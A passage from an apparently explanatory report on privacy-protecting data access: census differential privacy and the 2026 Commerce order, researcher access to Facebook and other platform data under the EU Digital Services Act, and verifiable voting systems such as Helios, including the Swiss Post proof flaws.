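A group of Florida Republicans brought another challenge in September 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026), the case was led by America First Legal, which President Trump's aide Stephen Miller co-founded. The plaintiffs claimed that differential privacy, along with the Bureau's estimates for dormitories and nursing homes that hadn't responded, had cost Florida two seats in Congress. Differential privacy can't have done so because, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets.

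In *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the suit in February without reaching that question. The plaintiffs had four years to sue after the Bureau released the redistricting data on 12 August 2021, and they filed about a month late. The court read their new complaint as an attack on the Bureau's estimates for missing people. It dismissed that complaint in July because it was also late and the plaintiffs hadn't shown an injury that a court could remedy.

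The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The questions in the motion concern standing, timing and the estimates for missing people. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed the case for the justices' conference of 13 November and showed no ruling by 28 November. Whatever the justices decide, the appeal is unlikely to settle whether differential privacy is lawful.

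Members of Congress have also attacked the method. A House bill of September 2025 would make the Bureau stop using differential privacy six months after becoming law, according to a summary on congress.wiki, which recorded no progress on the bill over the next three months. In *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (October 2025), Senator Jim Banks's office blamed the Biden administration for using the method, but the Bureau had announced the plan in December 2018, during Trump's first term.

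The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, then acted without Congress. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, bars the Bureau and its sister agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, broader groups or ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers synthetic data and the swapping of records, but does not affect the published 2020 results. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

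A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked. The Bureau has also acknowledged that noise made some people trust its figures less. This loss of trust matters because official statistics aren't much use if people don't believe them.

But coarsening involves the same trade-off. A published range of 0 to 49 is accurate for a block of 30 people but nearly useless for drawing a district. Abowd told NPR that he was "pretty sure" most mapmakers would find such redistricting data unusable. Coarsening also does not guarantee secrecy, as the brewery example shows. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects the order to result in less privacy, less usable data or both. Johnson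 and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards its standards for the 1980 census.

Dwork attributes the order to politics. She quotes an explainer by the Center for Renewing America, which was founded by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought. In it, the Center complains that even if the census asked about citizenship, differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' status. The statute forbids the Bureau to publish such information under any method. The order doesn't override the statute, so the Bureau will have to publish less where coarsening can't protect people. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Bureau's leaders said in August that they weren't discontinuing any products, but that the trade-off remained.

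### Who should choose epsilon

Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte had described the trade-off as a problem of social choice in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019). They treat a statistical agency like a factory that makes two products, accuracy and privacy, from the same raw material. An agency on their production frontier, which is the Pareto frontier for these two products, cannot improve one without harming the other.

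The Laplace mechanism is a simple example. If accuracy is minus the average squared error, it equals −2/ε². A small increase in epsilon then raises accuracy at a rate of 4/ε³, which is 4,000 at an epsilon of 0.1 but only 4 at an epsilon of 1. Giving up a little privacy therefore improves accuracy much more when epsilon is small.

Mathematics can describe this curve but can't determine which point on it to choose. Abowd and Schmutte argue that society should choose the point where its members consider the extra accuracy just worth the extra loss of privacy. Epsilon should be 1 if people would demand 4 units of accuracy in return for another unit of privacy loss, and 0.1 if they would demand 4,000.

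Individuals can't choose their own balance of accuracy and privacy, because everyone uses the same tables and has the same protection. Abowd and Schmutte therefore add up everyone's preferences, as economists do for national defence and other public goods. People's interests differ widely. Noise in the counts of poor children moves federal school money between districts, while a family that stands out from its neighbours may care more about privacy. Nobody has measured these preferences well enough to calculate the right epsilon.

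Congress hasn't chosen a balance between accuracy and privacy either. The statute is written as though the Bureau could publish useful tables and reveal nothing about anyone, which Dinur and Nissim showed to be impossible. In 2021 a committee of officials made the choice after consulting users, and expressed it as a number that outsiders could dispute. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, gave accuracy priority without providing such a number, and ruled out the method that had made the choice visible. Both decisions were political, and a later administration could revoke the Secretary's order before the 2030 census.

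### What improved over swapping

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected records mainly by swapping, which meant exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It concentrated on households that stood out from their neighbours. In 2010 it kept each block's total population exact, which is partly why mapmakers were used to treating block figures as precise. The Bureau never revealed how many households it swapped, because this would have helped anyone trying to undo the swaps. Users therefore couldn't tell how much swapping had distorted a table, and most treated the tables as if they were undistorted.

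Differential privacy remains secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the random numbers stay secret. The Bureau could therefore publish its code, its epsilon and the distribution of the noise. With the Laplace mechanism and an epsilon of 1, for example, a user can calculate that a published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. Users of the 2010 tables could not calculate a similar range for the error introduced by swapping.

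The corrections in the TopDown Algorithm made such calculations much harder for the published 2020 tables. In 2023, after the political scientist Justin Phillips sued for them, the Bureau released the noisy counts from before the corrections. Kenny and his colleagues found in 2024 that the noisy counts were too noisy to use without careful statistical modelling. They also found that the corrected tables were about as accurate as swapped ones, though errors could be substantial in small places.

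If so, the Bureau got roughly the accuracy of swapping with better protection against reconstruction, and users of its data could find out how the noise worked. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and privacy, though not by much. The Bureau still had to give up accuracy for privacy, and this was more obvious to everyone than before.

### Answers to the four questions

The noise partly hid individual answers from readers of the published tables, but the Bureau kept the full records. Because epsilon was large, the formal guarantee was weak, although the protection for a person's exact block was considerably stronger.

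The Census Bureau published a few exact figures, such as state populations and the number of homes on each block, and approximate figures for everything else. Readers could also draw conclusions about individuals from the makeup of their neighbourhoods, which differential privacy doesn't try to prevent.

Respondents had to trust the Bureau with their answers, as they had under swapping. They also had to trust it to add the noise correctly and keep the random numbers secret. Outsiders could check the published code, but not the confidential data that went into it. The 2026 order showed that respondents also depend on future governments, since a new Commerce Secretary can change how the Bureau protects the next census.

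The 2020 census would certainly have gone ahead without differential privacy. The Constitution requires a census, the Bureau had used swapping in earlier ones, and it is preparing the next one without noise. But the Bureau would have had to publish less detail or accept a greater risk of exposing people.

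## Researcher access to Facebook and other platforms

Facebook, like the Census Bureau, used differential privacy to release data in 2020. Unlike people who use census data, the academics who wanted Facebook's data were mostly studying the organization that supplied it. They hoped to learn whether Facebook spread false news and divided voters, so the company had an interest in what they found.

### A dataset of shared links

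In 2018 Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, visited Facebook to persuade it to share data with academics. King, Evans and colleagues recount in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data* (2020) that he was still in his hotel when he got an email asking what to do about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic who had collected them through an app. Three days later, he was asked to study the 2016 election. The scandal had given Facebook a reason to want independent research and an equally good reason to fear giving data to academics.

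King and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set up a nonprofit called Social Science One to vet researchers and host the data. According to Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook’s Role In Political Discourse*, charities gave $11 million for the research, and another nonprofit, the Social Science Research Council, managed the grants.

The founders expected the first release to take about two months, but it took 20, as they admitted in a statement quoted in Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020). The charities set Facebook a deadline and threatened to withdraw. In the meantime, Social Science One announced a smaller dataset of about 32 million links, which showed only how often people had shared each one publicly.

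The main dataset came out in February 2020. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, by King and Persily, describes more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, each of which users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. The dataset later grew to over 40 trillion numbers. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*, by Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues (2020), explains that the figures cover what people saw and what they did with it, broken down by month, country, age and gender. For Americans, the figures are also broken down by political leaning, estimated from the political pages they followed.

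According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), Facebook added noise to the counts but left the web addresses exact because users had already made them public. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports that the noise followed a bell curve centred on zero, and its variance depended on the type of interaction. People view far more links than they share, so hiding everything one person viewed takes more noise than hiding everything they shared. The formal guarantee applies to single actions, such as one person's click on one link, so it is weaker for someone who clicked on thousands.

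For some purposes the noise hardly mattered. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) used the data to estimate how popular different news sources were on Facebook and found the noise low enough for reliable results.

### What the noise does to a regression

The noise causes more trouble when researchers look for relationships between counts. Suppose that, across many links, every 10 additional clicks go with 2 additional shares. A regression of shares on the true numbers of clicks would give a slope of 0.2. Suppose also that the true click counts have a standard deviation of 40, and so a variance V of 1,600, and that the noise has the same variance, N. In a simple regression,

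estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + N),

which comes to 0.2 × 1,600 / 3,200, or 0.1. The researcher would conclude that clicks matter half as much as they really do. Some links have high published click counts only because of the noise, and no additional shares to go with them, which flattens the line. Adding more links wouldn't help, because the number of links doesn't appear in the formula.

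Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* warns that ignoring the noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. This can happen when a regression includes two related counts, such as clicks and views. Noise in the click counts hides part of the effect of clicks, and the regression wrongly attributes some of it to views. If views slightly reduce sharing, they may appear to increase it.

Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, correct for this by adapting existing methods for ordinary measurement error. In the example, the published click counts have a variance of 3,200. Because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, the researcher can work out that noise accounts for 1,600 of this, or half, and double the slope to recover 0.2. The margin of error at least doubles too, which makes small effects harder to detect. Evans and King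 say researchers can then read the results like an ordinary analysis of the confidential data, though this is only useful if those data are right.

### The missing Americans

In August 2021 Facebook published a Widely Viewed Content Report, which listed the most-seen links and posts in the United States. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that it didn't match the researchers' dataset, according to Engadget. On 10 September Facebook announced that it had accidentally left US users with no detectable political leaning out of the dataset. Allen and colleagues, in *Addendum to: Research note*, wrote that these users made up roughly half of Facebook's American users.

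Facebook blamed a technical error and said that the figures for other countries were sound. By then, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), academics had been using the data for two years in many studies of false and misleading information. The gap was especially damaging for that subject, since people who ignore political pages are probably less polarised than those who follow them. Facebook later corrected the data. Allen and colleagues, whose paper had appeared only weeks before the announcement, had to check how the error affected it.

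The noise probably did little to delay the discovery, since Giglietto found the discrepancy with the noise in place. The noise was sized to hide one person's click, so leaving out half a country's users would remove far more views from a popular link than the noise could hide. Adding up many links makes the noise even smaller relative to the total. At most, the noise may have given people an innocent explanation for small oddities they would otherwise have pursued.

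The main difficulty was that researchers saw only totals, which Facebook had computed from records nobody outside the company could check. A zero-knowledge proof that Facebook had done the arithmetic correctly would not have revealed the error either. Giglietto could make his comparison only because Facebook had published two overlapping sets of figures, and they would have matched if Facebook had made the same mistake in both.

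Cody Buntain, a researcher, told the New York Times that academics "shouldn't have trusted Facebook so much" and should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid. Facebook could have provided some of that evidence by publishing the number of users behind each country's counts, which anyone could have compared with its own claims about its audience. In a statement reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, Persily called the error a fundamental breach of Facebook's promises and said that governments should force companies to set up secure data-sharing programmes.

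### The 2020 election studies

A second group of academics worked directly with Facebook's own researchers. Facebook (2020) promised that users would have to give explicit consent, that the teams would register their hypotheses in advance, and that the results would appear in open-access journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the work and comment on it publicly. The safeguards were mainly these agreements and an outside observer, with little or no cryptography.

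This project nevertheless went deeper than the dataset of links, because the teams could change what people saw in their feeds and measure the effects. According to *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), published by Facebook's parent company, Meta, Wagner wrote that these changes had not reduced polarisation, and that removing reshared posts had left people knowing less about politics. Meta said the academics had been fully independent and that it hadn't paid them.

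Wagner agreed that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. But in his commentary in *Science*, quoted in an interview with Tech Policy Press, he called their independence "independence by permission" and said the project was not a model for future collaborations. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* gives one of his reasons, which is that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner said one could read this as an attempt to generate headlines saying that Facebook needed no new regulation. The company can influence what the public hears first even if every paper is honest.

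In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues disputed one of the experiments, which had compared Facebook's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. They objected in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed the algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. This had reduced misinformation in the group that kept the usual feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that the algorithm also does this in normal times. Meta controlled the system being measured, even though the academics controlled their own papers. Munger adds in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies.

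### Twitter, LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In 2022 Twitter announced that it would work with OpenMined on technology to let outsiders study data it couldn't publish. They would first use synthetic data to repeat Twitter's study of how its algorithm amplified political content, and would later get protected access to the real data. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* called the idea a thesis that still needed testing.

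That September, Twitter also joined New Zealand, the United States and Microsoft in a project to build OpenMined's tools for studying recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. The project was part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content that began after a gunman killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, told RNZ (2022) that the work was a key building block for research on algorithms.

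Elon Musk bought Twitter the following month. Gadde was one of the first people he fired, as The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* reported. He also disbanded the team that ran the partnership with OpenMined, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

Accounts differ on how far the work with Twitter got. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a collaboration with Twitter in 2023, but *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, lists only LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion as companies where the software was in use. Neither reports results from Twitter's data. Twitter did publish source code for its algorithms, but key parameters, trained models and data remained closed, according to *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024). Without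 these, outsiders can learn little from the code about what users see.

Four outside researchers got access to data at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. In the Dailymotion study, they developed their code on mock data and explained what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the proposal, then let the code run on the real data, which never left the company's server. LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers had to add noise using software from OpenDP, and LinkedIn set the privacy-loss budget for each query.

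The researchers asked how LinkedIn distributed job postings among industries and how Dailymotion's algorithms treated suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion did not disproportionately promote the most suggestive videos. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The researchers published these findings in a technical report.

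These findings don't show whether recommender systems lead people towards terrorist material, which was the worry behind the Christchurch Call's interest in algorithms. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) concluded that the best methods for studying such effects were the ones companies use internally. Researchers can learn what people would do with a different feed from an experiment like Meta's, but not from a log of what people saw. Knott and colleagues also warned that privacy-enhancing technologies are no substitute for talking to a company's engineers, who know how its systems work and what it already measures.

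The British case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two companies that agreed to fairly mild questions. Beers and Toner point out that the companies could reject any question they didn't like, and therefore want laws that would make companies accept important research projects. They argue that secrecy is no longer a conclusive excuse for refusing.

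### Access by right in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to eligible researchers who study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children's mental health. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *Karten auf den Tisch*, an explainer from the Berlin research institute HIIG.

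Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and likes, but they need a regulator's approval for internal data. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, a report on a Paris conference of November 2026, internal data include what individual users saw and the results of tests on algorithms. The test results are close to what Knott and colleagues had been asking for. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in a delegated act adopted in July 2025, which took effect that October.

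Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's briefing, describes how regulators vet researchers. Researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the one where the platform is established, which is usually Ireland. The regulator of the platform's country decides whether they qualify and whether the project would help people understand a systemic risk, then sends the platform a "reasoned request". The platform can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, and the two sides can go to mediation. Under the Act, a platform that asks for a change must propose another way to provide access. Secrecy is therefore a reason to negotiate the terms of access, which could include the use of a privacy-enhancing technology.

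Regulators can also require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse records but not take them away. An operator that both sides trust usually runs the system and checks results before releasing them. France has long used such a system for confidential state records, and the committee that decides who may see them handles nearly 750 applications a year. This arrangement is older and less elegant than PySyft, but it works at scale. Victor Alamercery of the European Commission acknowledged at the Paris conference that tighter security makes data harder to use.

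Researchers can't request data they don't know exists, so platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold. But Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and that platforms take the word to mean only anonymous totals in predefined datasets. On that reading, Article 40 would give researchers something much like Facebook's 2020 dataset.

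Compelling platforms to provide data does not solve the problem of verifying it either, although a false answer to a regulator may bring a penalty. Alamercery said that platforms supply the information about the risks they cause, and that researchers have to compare it with advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Giglietto did much the same in 2021.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for making public data unduly hard for researchers to get. In July 2026 it accepted a plan in which X promised to provide free access, screen applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping the site. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the EU's Board for Digital Services had considered the plan insufficient.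 X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, reports that by July X had not given direct access to any applicant in a shared tracker where researchers record their dealings with platforms. X undertook to stop excluding eligible researchers "in error", which Samuel reads as implying that its earlier refusals were honest mistakes.

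Access to internal data had hardly begun by June 2026. The Irish regulator had not sent any platform a request, according to Matheson, and had reportedly rejected one application. Facebook's voluntary release, despite its delays and errors, had given researchers far more to work with. But a legal right has the advantage of surviving a change of owner. Musk could end Twitter's partnership with OpenMined but not X's duties under the Act.

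### How far platforms resemble AI developers

The Act already applies to one AI developer. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine under the Act, because it has search functions and the Act has no category for AI services. Researchers may therefore be able to request records of how people use it. Beers and Toner suggest that the method used at Dailymotion could also work for chatbot logs, for example to measure how often a chatbot gives toxic answers. The experience with platforms is a good guide for records of this kind.

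Researcher access to platform data is a poor guide to protecting model weights. Adding noise to a platform's records can hide each person in them, but it can't protect a copy of a model. Leaks also do different kinds of harm. Leaked records expose users, who had no say in the access arrangement, while leaked weights give someone else a working product to sell or put to dangerous uses.

AI models are in one way easier to audit than platforms, because an evaluator can freeze a model, put it in an enclave and repeat the same tests a year later. The evaluator can also run new tests instead of relying on the developer's logs. A recommender system's effects depend on live users and on ranking rules that its owner may change during the study, as Facebook did in 2020. Laws now also require audits of some AI developers (see the later section on OpenAI's agents), and the weakness of Article 40 suggests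 that these laws will need someone who can check what the companies hand over.

### Answers to the four questions

The noise Facebook added to its data hid individual actions from the researchers, though it protected very active users less well. LinkedIn and Dailymotion kept their raw logs on their own servers. All the companies kept their trained ranking models secret.

The Facebook dataset contained approximate figures for tens of millions of links, but a later correction revealed that half of the American users had been missing. The results from LinkedIn and Dailymotion revealed only what the companies had agreed to let researchers calculate.

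The technology did not reduce researchers' need to trust the companies to supply complete and accurate data. Researchers also had to trust the companies not to withdraw. Users had to trust Facebook to add the noise properly, and LinkedIn and Dailymotion to review the researchers' code carefully.

Facebook had promised to share data before it settled on differential privacy, so it would probably have released some anyway. But after Cambridge Analytica, it seems very unlikely that the company would have published trillions of numbers about its users' behaviour without strong protection. The election studies show that Meta could give researchers much deeper access through agreements alone when it wanted to. According to Beers and Toner, the software spared both sides an extensive legal review at Dailymotion, but there is no sign that it led either Dailymotion or LinkedIn to accept researchers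 it had previously refused.

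## Elections that voters can verify

Facebook's data left out half of its American users for two years, and outsiders were slow to notice because only the company knew what the records should contain. Elections are easier to check in this respect because every voter knows how she voted. Verifiable voting systems let her check her own entry and anyone check the total, without showing how anyone else voted.

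Paper elections also aim to be both secret and verifiable. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, defines ballot secrecy strictly, so that not even the organisers may see anyone's vote. It adds that a paper election can be verified only as well as observers can watch it. Cryptographic voting systems replace much of the watching with proofs. Voters have used these systems for years, so there is some evidence on whether a sound proof makes people trust a result.

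### Three checks

An end-to-end verifiable system offers three checks:

- Cast as intended: the encrypted ballot contains the choice the voter made.
- Recorded as cast: that ballot reached the public record unchanged.
- Counted as recorded: the announced result follows from the ballots on the record.

A receipt showing the vote would make the first two checks easy, but the voter could also show it to someone who had bribed or threatened her. The system should therefore let her check her vote without giving her anything that would prove to someone else how she voted.

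### A vote in Helios

Helios is a free, browser-based voting system that Ben Adida released in 2008 and that universities and professional societies use. Before the election, several trustees each choose a secret number, and Helios combines the matching public numbers into one public key. Anyone can encrypt a ballot with this key, but all the trustees have to cooperate to decrypt anything. Voting then takes four steps:

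1. The voter makes her choice. Her browser encrypts it and shows her a tracking number, which is a fingerprint of the encrypted ballot.
2. She can cast this ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the browser must reveal the random number it used. She can then repeat the encryption with other software and see whether the ballot with that fingerprint really contained her choice. An opened ballot is no longer secret, so Helios discards it and the browser encrypts her vote again.
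3. When she is satisfied, she casts a ballot without opening it. Helios puts it on a public board, where she can look for her tracking number.
4. After voting closes, Helios combines the encrypted ballots, and the trustees decrypt only the total.

The challenge works because the browser has to commit to the ballot before the voter reveals whether they will open it. If the browser alters one ballot in ten, each challenge has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the tampering.

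The tally relies on a form of encryption in which multiplying encrypted ballots adds the votes inside them. For example, suppose that after every calculation, everyone divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. Three trustees choose the secrets 1, 2 and 3, so the public key is 2^(1+2+3), or 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. To encrypt a vote v (1 for yes, 0 for no), the browser picks a random number r and publishes two numbers, 2^r and 2^v × 18^r.

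| Voter | v | r | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Product | | | 6 | 2 |

Each trustee raises the first product, 6, to the power of their own secret. This gives 6, 13 and 9, which multiply to 12 modulo 23. Dividing the second product, 2, by 12 gives 4, because 4 × 12 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23. Since 4 is 2², there were two yes votes. Nobody decrypted an individual ballot to get this total. Anyone could break this example by trying every possibility, so Helios uses numbers hundreds of digits long.

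A cheating voter could encrypt a number other than 0 or 1. *Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Groth, 2013) gives the example of a ballot worth −100 votes for Bob. To prevent this, each ballot carries a zero-knowledge proof that it contains a permitted value. Each trustee also proves that they decrypted their part correctly.

A dishonest Helios server could still cast ballots for people who never voted, and those people have little reason to look at the board. A voter who wants to sell her vote can extract the random number from her browser and show it to the buyer, which is why Adida recommended Helios only for elections with little risk of coercion.

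### A valid proof of a false result

In 2019 Swiss Post published the code of a new voting system made by the Spanish firm Scytl. Lewis and colleagues said in a talk that year that the system was being certified for use by up to 100% of voters in the cantons that chose it. It passed encrypted votes through a series of servers instead of adding them up in encrypted form. Each server shuffled and re-encrypted the ballots so that nobody could match them to voters, then published a proof that it had not added or changed any.

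Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* that a server could change votes and still produce a proof that the official software accepted. In one demonstration, they fed in the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 and got out 2, 3, 3 and 7, with a valid proof.

The fault lay in the commitments inside the proof. The system sealed a value m by choosing a random r and publishing g^m × h^r, where g and h are public numbers. With the small numbers from the Helios example, g could be 2 and h could be 18. A server that seals the value 2 with r = 3 publishes 2² × 18³, which leaves a remainder of 6. But 2³ × 18¹ also leaves 6, so the server can later claim to have sealed a 3. With numbers of realistic size, finding a second m and r that give the same result is infeasible unless the server knows the exponent that turns g into h (here, 6). The Swiss code let the server generate g and h itself,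 without requiring proof that it hadn't kept this exponent.

In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Lewis and colleagues described a second flaw. To avoid an exchange of questions and answers, the system computed the verifier's challenge from the statement being proved, but it left out part of the statement. A cheat could therefore see the challenge first and adjust the missing part to fit. A server could then "prove" that a valid vote decrypted to nonsense, and the vote would not count. Unlike fraud using the first flaw, which left no trace, this would have produced a suspicious number of spoiled ballots. A peer-reviewed 2020 paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, concluded that both the voters' own checks and the public check of the count had failed.

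None of this disproved the underlying mathematics. Teague blames some forgeries on ordinary bugs and others on a subtle mismatch between what a component's security proof assumes and how a system uses it. The shuffle proof was sound if nobody knew the relation between g and h, but the programmers had not made sure of that.

Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from insiders. That was probably true, but the proofs were supposed to protect voters even from Swiss Post's insiders. The company withdrew an older system, which some cantons were already using, from the May 2019 vote and discontinued it that July. It kept developing the new one and acquired the rights to Scytl's source code in 2020. Trials resumed in 2023 with the improved version.

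### Votes that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, uses Helios to elect its officers. In 2025 it appointed three trustees, who each held one part of the key, and decrypting the votes required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Nobody could compute the result, so the IACR had to void the election for three directors and four officers.

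Turner (2025) reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association reran the vote from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Under the new rules, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and all three had to follow written procedures for looking after their keys.

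A two-of-three rule can work by making the key the point where a straight line crosses an axis and giving each trustee a different point on that line. Any two trustees can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one point alone is useless. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing their point, the chance of losing the election result is about 0.03%, compared with about 3% if all three points were needed.

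The change allows two trustees to collude, as readers noted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The association had originally required all three parts to prevent this. Two colluding trustees could decrypt individual ballots as well as the total, though they still couldn't publish a false total without forging a proof. Requiring three parts out of five would protect against both lost parts and collusion between two trustees, but the association would have to find two more careful trustees.

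A similar failure occurred in a public election on 8 March 2026. The canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes, most of them from Swiss citizens living abroad. Officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked, according to a government spokesman quoted in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel*. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026) reports that decryption went smoothly in the three other cantons running trials. The Federal Chancellery said that the national results were too clear for the missing votes to have changed them, but that the canton had violated the voters' political rights.

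The encryption kept the votes secret in both cases, even from the people who were supposed to count them. Neither failure produced a false result, and the IACR's public election page showed whose part of the key was missing. The cause in Basel was less obvious. According to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*, prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry on initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its trial until the end of the year. The canton and the Chancellery both said that Swiss Post's system had worked. The political scientist Michael Hermann answered that any human error was also an error of the system, and called the episode "devastating for electronic voting". Voters don't seem to give much credit for sound cryptography when their votes can't be counted.

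### Who checks, and who understands

Estonians have voted online since 2005 and have been able to check their votes since 2013. After voting on a computer, they can scan a code with a phone to retrieve the stored ballot and see whom it is for. Although the check takes a minute and requires no mathematics, people checked only 3.4% of online votes in 2013 and about 4% or 5% in most elections since, according to the country's electoral statistics. Voters can't check the count this way, and leave that to auditors.

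Helios requires more work from voters. Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues tested it and two other verifiable systems on 37 people in 2014. Across the three systems, participants cast only 58% of their ballots and verified even fewer. The sample was small and designers have since improved such interfaces, but losing ballots at that rate is a more serious problem than fraud.

People can also look at evidence and miss an error in it. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election with 241 participants. The machines printed each person's choices on paper with one changed, an error participants could find by reading, with no cryptography involved. Without prompting, 40% of participants examined the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker about the error.

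Swiss voters who vote online receive a sheet of codes by post and compare them with the codes shown on screen after they vote. Kulyk and colleagues (2020) tested the sheet and the screens on 128 people and found that redesigning them made participants significantly better at noticing a manipulated vote.

There is less evidence about voters' confidence. Mihkel Solvak (2020) found that Estonians who checked their votes tended to be young men and were more confident that the system had counted their votes correctly. But people choose whether to check, so checking may not have caused all of the difference. Distler and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which 38 people used one of two versions of a voting app. Those who saw its security mechanisms at work had a better experience overall than those who didn't. This is encouraging, but an app could display a convincing animation of encryption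 without encrypting anything, so a feeling of security is weak evidence that people can tell a sound system from a broken one.

### The German objection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court doesn't consider confidence enough. In the 2005 federal election, about two million Germans voted on computers that stored their votes only electronically. Two voters, Ulrich and Joachim Wiesner, challenged this, and in March 2009 the court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

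The court derived its rule from the principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Elections must be public, so a citizen must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. A federal institute had tested sample machines, and officials had kept the machines secure, but the court held that such measures could not replace checks by citizens themselves. It let the election stand because there was no evidence that errors had affected the result. It also left room for electronic voting if voters could check it another way, for instance with a paper record.

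A Helios voter can compare tracking numbers without any training, but she would need training to judge the proof that an encrypted ballot added one to the right total. Software can check the proof for her, but she then has to trust the programmer, which seems unlikely to satisfy the court. A hand count of paper ballots does satisfy it, because anyone who can count can follow the process.

### Relying on experts and a few checkers

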